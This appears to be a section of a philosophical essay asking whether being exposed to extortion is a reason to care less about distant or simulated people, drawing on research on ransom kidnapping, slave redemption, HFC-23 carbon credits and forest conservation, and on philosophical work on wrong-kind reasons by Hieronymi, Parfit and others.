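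Tim Lohse and Andreas Nyga (2025) studied what ransoms pay for by comparing attacks by JNIM and a rival group between 2017 and 2023, in the 90 days after a ransom. According to Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?*, two payments to JNIM preceded a rise in the number or intensity of its attacks. Two cases are very few, and the study counts attacks, not kidnappings. The finding gives a government a reason to refuse to pay, but that reason would hold even if refusing deterred no kidnappers.

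### Buying slaves in order to free them

During Sudan's civil war, foreign charities bought slaves and set them free. In the autumn of 2000, an American student went there with one of them, Christian Solidarity International, and was able to free 4,000 people. The donors included a class of schoolchildren in Denver. Another charity, Christian Freedom International, argued that the purchases could make the situation worse by giving slave raiders more customers.

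Karlan and Krueger (2007), in *Some Simple Analytics of Slave Redemption*, the first chapter of Appiah and Bunzl's book *Buying Freedom*, use supply and demand to analyse this worry:

1. The charities enter the market as additional buyers, so the price of a slave rises.
2. The higher price puts off some of the people who would have bought slaves to keep.
3. It also gives raiders a reason to capture more people.
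4. Everyone the charities buy is therefore either someone an owner would otherwise have kept or someone raiders would otherwise have left alone.

If the charities buy *R* people and raiders capture *S* extra people in response, the number left in slavery falls by *R* − *S*. *S* can't be greater than *R*, because raiders capture more people only if the price rises, and a higher price also makes owners buy fewer. So in this model the charities can't increase the number of people in slavery, though they may fail to reduce it.

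For small purchases, raiders replace about *s*/(*s* + *d*) of the people the charities free, where *s* is the percentage by which captures rise when the price goes up by one per cent, and *d* is the percentage by which owners' purchases fall. If the two are equal, raiders capture one new person for every two the charities free. If raiders can't capture more people however high the price, *s* is zero and every purchase frees someone without leading to another capture. If owners will pay any price, *d* is zero and every purchase leads to another capture, the same one-for-one exchange that Sandler described for ransoms.

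Cowen and Tabarrok illustrate the difference in their economics textbook with two invented markets, both starting with 1,000 slaves sold at 15 dollars each. Raiders can't respond to the price in the first, *Slave Redemption Works Best When the Supply Curve for Slaves Is Perfectly Inelastic*, but they can in the second, *Slave Redemption When the Supply Curve Is Not Perfectly Inelastic*.

| After the charities enter | Raiders can't respond | Raiders respond |
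|---|---|---|
| Price | $50 | $30 |
| People captured and sold | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| People the charities free | 800 | 1,600 |
| People left in slavery | 200 | 600 |
| Net fall in the number enslaved | 800 | 400 |
| Cost per person of the net fall | $50 | $120 |

The charities free twice as many people in the second market but do half as much good by this measure. They may do harm overall, because 1,200 more people go through a raid and a period of captivity. If being captured is more than a third as bad as remaining in slavery, the harm of the extra captures outweighs the benefit of having 400 fewer people remain in slavery.

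In *Slave Redemption When it Takes Time to Redeem Slaves*, Rogers and Swinnerton reach a related conclusion with a different model, in which buyers and sellers need time to find each other. A charity may reach a captive before an owner does, which slows the flow of people into slavery, but the number of people captured can still rise. This can happen without a rise in price, so a charity that watched only the price could miss the harm.

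Neither model measures what happened in Sudan, but they show what one would need to know, above all how many more people raiders could capture if the price went up. They also show which people were captured because of the ransoms, which matters for the extortion argument. In the second market, raiders would have captured 1,000 people anyway, so by the baseline test the charities are trading for them. Raiders captured the other 1,200 only because someone would pay to free captives, as an extortionist would. If donors had been indifferent, those 1,200 people would not have been captured, but 400 more people would have ended up in slavery.

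### Factories that produced more waste

Carbon markets came closer to a real experiment. HFC-23 is a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22, and under the Kyoto Protocol's rules a tonne of it counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A factory that burned the gas could earn credits and sell them to companies or governments that had to meet emissions targets. At 5 dollars a credit, burning one tonne would bring in 58,500 dollars, far more than the burning cost. A factory could therefore profit by making more of the gas and destroying it.

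In *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss (2015) compared how much waste gas factories generated before and after the factories could earn credits for generating more of it. SF6 is another powerful greenhouse gas. All the projects increased their waste to unprecedented levels once this became possible. There were only a few projects and no similar factories outside the scheme for comparison, but the timing makes chance an unlikely explanation.

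The damage came indirectly, through the credits. If a factory makes an extra tonne of HFC-23 and burns it, almost none of it reaches the atmosphere. But the credits the factory earns for burning it allow their buyer to emit another 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so total emissions rise even though the factory has done what it was paid to do.

This was a perverse incentive rather than extortion in the full sense, because nobody had to threaten anyone. The buyers had a standing offer to pay for destroyed gas, so the factories supplied more gas to destroy. The factories were like the neighbour who plays loud music in order to be paid to stop, except that the neighbour has to ask for the money. If a factory owner had threatened to make extra gas and release it unless the buyers paid, that would have been extortion. The case still supports the first half of the extortion argument, since the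 offer to pay for preventing a harm led people to create more of what could cause it.

The credit market is weaker evidence about caring, because many of the buyers wanted the cheapest way to meet a legal obligation and would have accepted credits from anywhere. Someone who cared about the climate itself would have wanted to know whether the gas would have existed without the payment.

### Forests whose owners wait for a buyer

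A forest exists before anyone offers money to save it. Harstad's *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (2016) examines why buyers who value a forest more than its owner does so often fail to save it. The owner is tempted to cut it down but would rather sell it to a conservationist for a better price. If he is sure she will buy soon, he leaves the trees standing, but if she is sure he will do that, she has no reason to pay. The only stable outcome is therefore one in which she sometimes buys and he sometimes cuts.

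A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. The owner would gain 40 by cutting the forest, the conservationist would lose 100 if it were cut, and the price is 50. Each year she decides whether to buy, and if she doesn't, he decides whether to cut. Both count a gain or loss a year from now at 90 per cent of what it would be worth today.

- The owner is willing to wait only if there is at least a 4 in 9 chance that she'll buy next year. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × (4/9 × 50 + 5/9 × 40), which is 40, the same as cutting now.
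- The conservationist is willing to pay only if there is at least a 1 in 11 chance that he'll cut this year. Waiting then costs her 1/11 × 100 + 10/11 × 45, which is 50, the same as buying now.

At exactly these chances, neither the owner nor the conservationist gains by changing course, and the forest is eventually cut down about one time in ten. Cutting it down is wasteful, since both would have preferred a sale. But if nobody had cared about the forest, the owner would have cut it down at once, so the conservationist's concern saves it about nine times in ten. In Fred's case, by contrast, the aliens put the simulated people in danger because he cared about them.

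Caring more can make the forest safer. If she values it at 200 and the price is still 50, a 1 in 31 chance of cutting is enough to make her willing to pay, and the forest is cut down only about 4 per cent of the time. The owner would probably respond by raising his price, which might give him much of her gain.

The result depends on his having a use for the timber. If cutting the trees would cost him money, he would leave them alone in a world without conservationists. He could then make money from the forest only by threatening to destroy it, and Harstad's market would work like the aliens' ultimatum.

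### Distance and the remedies people used

Ransom kidnapping mostly exploits close attachments, so it gives little support to the idea that concern for distant outcomes is what exposes people to extortion. Kidnappers in the Sahel take local people most often and foreigners least often. In Colombia, kidnappers took more than 2,000 people in some years, and only a tiny fraction were foreigners. Even when a hostage is thousands of miles from home, the people most willing to pay are usually his family or his employer.

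The schoolchildren in Denver are a better example of distant concern, since they had no ties to the people they helped to free. The conservationist may be as far from her forest, and the credits for burning HFC-23 were supposed to protect people all over the world, including some not yet born. But in all these cases sellers could communicate with buyers and collect their money. These markets cover only middle distances, where a thing is hard to guard but easy to bargain over. They are not evidence about people a million years from now or regions that no signal can reach.

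Nobody in these cases had to stop caring to reduce the harm. Families of kidnap victims in the United States routinely pay ransoms, often with the FBI's help, but kidnapping is uncommon there because kidnappers are likely to go to prison for a long time. These families care intensely and give in, so on the extortion argument they should be ideal targets. Good policing protects them by making kidnapping riskier, and Jenkins considers capturing kidnappers and destroying their gangs the most powerful factor in reducing the crime.

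Police can't do the same in the Sahel, so governments have instead advised their citizens to stay away and argued about payment. Italy and Colombia outlawed ransoms for a time, with little apparent effect. *Closing the Gap*, from the British defence institute RUSI, considers a ban that governments would enforce, but concludes that they aren't ready to commit to one. Its other options are to leave negotiations to private insurers, or to let private parties pay while international institutions keep the payments as low as possible. Both would reduce what kidnappers earn from a family's concern while still letting the family get its relative back.

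For waste gas, the most useful remedy was to change what the money paid for. A scheme can limit a factory's credits to the amount of waste it produced before the credits existed, so that making more earns nothing. The European Union went further and stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market in 2013. The 2016 Kigali Amendment, an international agreement, requires its members to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable, so a factory in a member country no longer has to be paid to do it.

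A charity that frees slaves can't set a limit like this as easily, because it would have to know which captives the raiders would have taken anyway. It could instead spend its money on protecting villages from raids, which would make people harder to capture. A conservationist can rent a forest year by year, which Harstad expects foreign buyers to do when protecting the forest themselves would be expensive. She can stop paying if the owner starts cutting, but she will have to find the rent every year.

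## Whether being exploitable is a reason to care less

Suppose that Fred could stop caring about simulated people, and that extortionists would believe him and leave him alone. He would then have a good reason to follow Michael's list of steps. But this may not count against the concern itself, because an attitude can be unwise to have even when its object fully deserves it.

The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson describe a rich and generous friend who is touchy about envy and will give you less if he suspects that you envy his possessions. That is a good reason not to envy him, but it has nothing to do with whether his possessions are enviable. Fred's exposure to extortion seems to be like the friend's touchiness, in that it makes an attitude disadvantageous without settling whether the attitude is correct.

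### Right and wrong kinds of reason

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004), in *The Strike of the Demon*, discuss this example and some stranger ones. In one, borrowed from Roger Crisp, an evil demon will inflict severe pain on you unless you prefer a saucer of mud. In their own version, the demon tries to extort admiration by threatening to punish you severely unless you admire him. You then have a strong reason to admire him, but he is no more admirable than before. They mention that he could promise a reward instead, so the example doesn't depend on a threat.

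The case is a problem for the popular theory that a thing is valuable if it is fitting to admire, desire or otherwise favour it. If every good reason to admire the demon made admiration fitting, he could make himself admirable by threatening people. Defenders of the theory therefore need to separate the right kind of reason from the wrong kind. *The Relevance of the Wrong Kind of Reasons* credits the 2004 paper with shaping the debate about how to do this.

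The same distinction applies in reverse to the extortion argument. A good reason not to care about someone doesn't always show that she matters less. If it always did, a kidnapper could make his hostage matter less by threatening to kill her, because the threat gives people who care about her a reason not to.

Asking whether a reason comes from a fact about the object or a fact about the attitude does not settle where to draw the line, because a defender of the extortion argument could say that exploitability is a fact about the object. The demon's readiness to punish people is a fact about the demon. That pebble heaps are easy to build is a fact about the heaps, and that a computer can make a trillion copies of the simulated people is a fact about those people. Requiring that people admire the demon for the same feature that gives them their reason does not help either, because he can demand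 that they admire him for his determination to punish them.

Pamela Hieronymi (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Reason*, offers a better test. She holds that a reason is a consideration that bears on a question, and that for many attitudes, settling a certain question amounts to having the attitude. Suppose the mob will kill you unless you testify convincingly that the butler committed a murder, and you are a terrible liar. The threat may convince you that it would be good to believe the butler did it, but you still won't believe it. The butler's wish for revenge is a different sort of reason because it bears on whether he did it, and if you find the evidence convincing, you thereby believe he is guilty. Hieronymi calls reasons like the evidence "constitutive" and reasons like the threat "extrinsic". If you have only extrinsic reasons for a belief, the most you can do is act on yourself to bring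 it about.

She also applies the test to resentment. Someone might forgive a wrong because it no longer matters in the way it did. If they learn only that resentment is bad for them, they can't forgive for that reason, though they might take a drug to get rid of the feeling.

Michael's procedure is like the drug. If Fred heard that a thousand extortionists were looking for people who cared about simulations, he might conclude that not caring would be safer, but he wouldn't conclude that the torture was nothing to worry about. If he learned instead that the copies felt nothing, his concern might disappear without any procedure, because he would have found out something about the copies.

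The two kinds of reason can overlap. Hieronymi imagines that you are interviewing people to run a propaganda campaign, and one candidate has arranged things so that you would benefit from believing she is the best person for the job. Her success in arranging this is some evidence that she is. Similarly, the fact that a concern is exploitable could occasionally be evidence about its merit. If Fred discovered that the aliens had spent years persuading humans to care about pebble heaps, and that they now planned to profit from it, he should trust his concern for heaps less, because he would have learned that it came from an unreliable source. But he has no evidence that the aliens had any part in his concern for simulated people.

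### Sceptics about the second kind

Some philosophers think the demon gives you a reason to want to admire him, and to try to, but no reason to admire him. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen attribute this view to Allan Gibbard and to Parfit in his later work. Parfit's example is someone who knows he will be tortured tomorrow. He might be better off wanting this, because he could then look forward to it. That could make it rational to give himself the desire, but the desire would still be irrational. A blog post, *Rational Irrationality and Act/Attitude Asymmetries* (2010), calls such attitudes cases of fortunate irrationality.

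Gibbard describes a courtier of Cleopatra's who has good grounds to be angry at her for ordering an unjust execution but would be in danger if he were. According to Gibbard, it is rational for him to be angry and rational for him to want not to be. D'Arms and Jacobson find this hard to accept, because a courtier who could feel whatever he endorsed feeling would be angry, at great risk to himself, while wishing in vain that he weren't. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen add that useful effects plainly give reasons for actions, so it is odd to deny that they can give reasons for attitudes.

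This dispute makes little difference to the extortion argument, because on either view Fred learns nothing about how much the torture matters from being exploitable. If the sceptics are right, being exploitable gives him a reason to make himself stop caring but no reason not to care. If their critics are right, it gives him both, but the reason not to care is of the wrong kind to show that his concern is mistaken.

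This defeats the argument only if its conclusion is that distant things don't merit concern. The original comment called caring about them stupid and crazy, which could just mean that caring is imprudent, as envying the touchy friend would be. On that reading, the conclusion can be true of some concerns, but it is much less interesting, because some of people's best concerns are imprudent.

### Schelling's answer to armed robbery

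Parfit describes a case in which someone has an excellent reason to change how he responds to threats against the people he loves most. A robber breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. He orders the owner to open a safe full of gold within five minutes, or he will start shooting the owner's children one by one. Giving him the gold would be a mistake, because the family could tell the police the make and number of his car, and he would probably kill them all to stop them from doing so. Refusing would also be a mistake, because the robber might shoot one child to show that he was serious.

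The owner has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks some. Soon he is reeling about the room, telling the robber that he loves his children and therefore wants him to kill them. When the robber tortures him, the owner says that it is agony and asks him to go on. The robber can't get the safe open by threatening him while he is in this state. The owner is also less likely to write down the number of the car, so the robber has less reason to kill him and might as well leave.

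Parfit concludes that it was rational for the owner to take the drug, although what he does under its influence is irrational. He calls this "rational irrationality". It would even be irrational for the owner to bring himself back to his senses while the robber was still there, but that doesn't make his drugged behaviour rational.

The case gives the extortion argument some support because it shows that exposure to extortion can be a good reason to change oneself, even when the concern is love for one's own children. But the owner takes the drug because his children matter enormously to him, so his reason for taking it would undermine itself if it were also evidence that they mattered less. The drug also leaves his love in place, at least by his own account, but stops it from guiding what he does, which makes the drug closer to a refusal policy than to Michael's procedure. Its effects are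 also temporary and visible to the robber.

Fred might likewise stop caring to protect the simulated people, or just to get rid of his nightmares, as someone might take a sleeping pill. Either could be a sensible reason to stop caring, but stopping wouldn't make the torture any less bad.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think "rational irrationality" is a misleading name for what happens in the demon cases. In the usual examples, a state of mind has benefits, but acting on it does harm. The demon rewards the attitude itself, and nobody has to act on it. Fred's case resembles both, because indifference itself would make him safer, but acting on it could harm the people in the spheres.

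Another of Parfit's cases may help us judge what Fred does afterwards. A criminal threatens to have a man's children killed unless the man lets himself be filmed in an obscene act. The criminal will later use the film to threaten the man's career and get him to help with minor crimes. Parfit thinks the man ought to allow the filming, even though the man knows he will later give in. Yet it will still be wrong of him to help with the crimes merely to save his career. Similarly, Fred could be right to make himself indifferent and still act wrongly if he later refused to press a button that would release a trillion people. This assumes that he owed them help, which someone who shares Thud's values would dispute.

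### If values are arbitrary

Fred isn't sure that there is a right answer. He has found no inconsistency in Thud's position, and he tells Michael that the value one places on simulations "seems to be an arbitrary choice". If so, the comparison with the touchy friend fails, because there is no separate question of whether simulated people merit concern. Fred may then have only the advantages and disadvantages of caring to base his decision on.

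Some attitudes do work like this. Hieronymi points out that the proper reasons to suppose something for the sake of argument, or to imagine that there is no heaven, are that doing so would be useful or that somebody asked. A hobby can be similar. A collector who learns that forgers are targeting rare stamps may switch to coins, and it would be misplaced to object that the forgeries have no bearing on the merits of stamps.

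A currency that is easy to forge is a bad currency. Constructivists, who hold that people make values through their own valuing or reasoning rather than discover them, can apply the same thinking to ethics. If people construct values partly to solve practical problems, a value that is easy to exploit may be a bad value for the same reason. On this view, being exploitable can be the right kind of reason to care less, since anyone designing something should consider how others could abuse it.

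That is the most favourable setting for the extortion argument, but Fred's remark doesn't establish it. He never chose his concern, and consistency is a very weak test. Someone who cared only about the pain of people born on even-numbered days would also be consistent, but we wouldn't conclude that caring about everyone else's pain is an arbitrary choice.

Hieronymi also doubts that valuing could be voluntary in the way that supposing is. If you could adopt an attitude just by deciding that it would be useful, the attitude couldn't express a conviction that its object was valuable. The collector may have no such conviction, since he might happily admit that stamps are no better than coins. Fred's nightmares suggest that his concern is different from the collector's.

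Even if every value is arbitrary, a further difficulty is that extortion creates a conflict between two concerns, and being exploitable doesn't determine which one to give up. In the original comparison, an extortionist demanded 60 for sparing something that Fred valued at 100. Fred could avoid this loss by ceasing to value the thing, but also by ceasing to mind about the 60. Similarly, in the story, he could make himself indifferent to the deaths of ten billion citizens. He would then lose nothing he cared about by surrendering, and if the aliens kept their word, the torture would stop. Nobody recommends this. Anyone who says that Fred should obviously stop caring about the simulated people must already think that the citizens have a better claim, and needs a separate argument for that.

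An extortionist who found Fred indifferent to one demand could make another, just as he could threaten something else if Fred didn't care about the first threat.

### How different views of ethics treat exposure

Moral realists hold that some things matter whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. For a realist, the benefits of not caring about simulated people don't affect whether those people matter, just as the benefits of believing that the Earth is flat don't affect its shape. Fred may still have practical reasons to make himself stop caring, but he would be making himself blind to something real.

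He would also find it difficult. Parfit imagines a man with a fatal illness who pays a hypnotist to make him believe he is healthy. The hypnotist must also make him forget the treatment, because he couldn't keep the belief if he remembered how he got it. If Fred's concern rests on a belief that torture is bad whoever suffers it, Michael may have to make him forget why he came.

Subjectivists hold that what matters for a person depends on what she cares about, or would care about if she knew the facts and had thought them through. On this view, being exploitable can more easily be a reason to care less. Fred dislikes the aliens' power over him, and on reflection he might find that he cares more about being free of it than about the simulated people.

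But a subjectivist has to be careful about what counts as reflection. Fred might think hard about what the copies are going through and find that it no longer moves him. Or he might calculate which of his concerns benefit him and keep only those. If such a calculation could settle what was valuable for him, the demon could make himself admirable to anyone he frightened badly enough. A subjectivist who finds this absurd needs the distinction between kinds of reason as much as a realist does. She can use it, because Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen explain that judgements about reasons for attitudes may state facts or merely express recommendations. She has to accept that Thud makes no mistake if careful thought about the copies leaves him unmoved, but he would then be right because of what he cares about, not because he is safe from the aliens.

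A contractualist such as Scanlon asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and exposure to extortion is a burden that some principles impose. People could reasonably reject a principle that required them to give up everything they had whenever someone threatened a stranger, so exposure can limit what they owe others. But the victims can object to principles too, and it is hard to see how they could be expected to accept one that gave them less protection because they were easy to torture.

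A principle against paying extortionists has a better chance of being accepted. As in the earlier example, a policy of refusing to pay can be better for potential hostages when captivity itself is bad enough, so a person might agree to it before knowing whether anyone would kidnap her. A contractualist must first decide whether we owe simulated people a justification, and how easily aliens can threaten them doesn't help answer that question.

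### Exploitable moral codes

Rule consequentialists judge acts by rules, and judge rules by how good the results would be if people generally accepted them. They can therefore take exploitability into account openly. If a rule would attract a great many threats, that is one of its bad effects.

Suppose a society is choosing between three rules about distant people. As in an earlier example, it would lose 5 to extortionists if it paid them and 1 if it refused. Suppose also that indifference would attract no threats, which is the assumption most favorable to indifference. The table shows the overall results when concern would lead people to do 20 units of good for those far away, and when they could do no good.

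| Rule | Result if people can do 20 units of good | Result if they can do none |
|---|---|---|
| Help distant people, and pay to protect them | 15 | −5 |
| Help distant people, but never pay extortionists | 19 | −1 |
| Ignore distant people | 0 | 0 |

Indifference is the best rule only if concern would do less than 1 unit of good. With other numbers it could be best in more cases, for example if extortionists ignored refusals. But the harm from being exploitable always has to be weighed against everything else that concern would lead people to do. Parfit thought that the morality with the best effects would require much more of the rich than people now accept. He suggested that people in richer nations might have to give away a quarter or even half of their incomes every year. A code chosen for its effects could therefore require far more concern for distant strangers, even after accounting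 for the harm from extortion.

The choice of rule also doesn't change how bad torture is. Rule consequentialists have to decide how bad an outcome is before they can say which rule would prevent more of it. If they gave simulated people less weight before choosing a rule, because simulated people are easy to threaten, they would count exposure to threats twice, once against the rule and once against the victims. They would also think that threats did less harm when carried out, so they would have less reason to discourage them.

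Rules can also differ between roles. Parfit finds it plausible that governments shouldn't give in to threats like the criminal's, because doing so would expose them to more threats, but he thinks the father should give in to save his children. One reader of Freeman's story argued similarly that Thud, whose job was to protect the people of Earth, had a duty to stop people like Fred from making Earth look like a "pushover planet". A rule for generals could require this while leaving everyone, including generals, free to care about simulated people.

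It might be easier to teach people a simpler lesson, that simulated people don't matter. Consequentialists can't rule this out in principle. Parfit accepts that it might be best for people to believe that stealing is wrong in itself, even if it is bad only because of its effects. But he also warns that people who have forgotten why they adopted a useful belief won't revise it when circumstances change, and suggests that a few should keep the evidence as a precaution. If it later became possible to free simulated people, a society taught to ignore them wouldn't notice, while one taught only to refuse extortionists would still want to free them.
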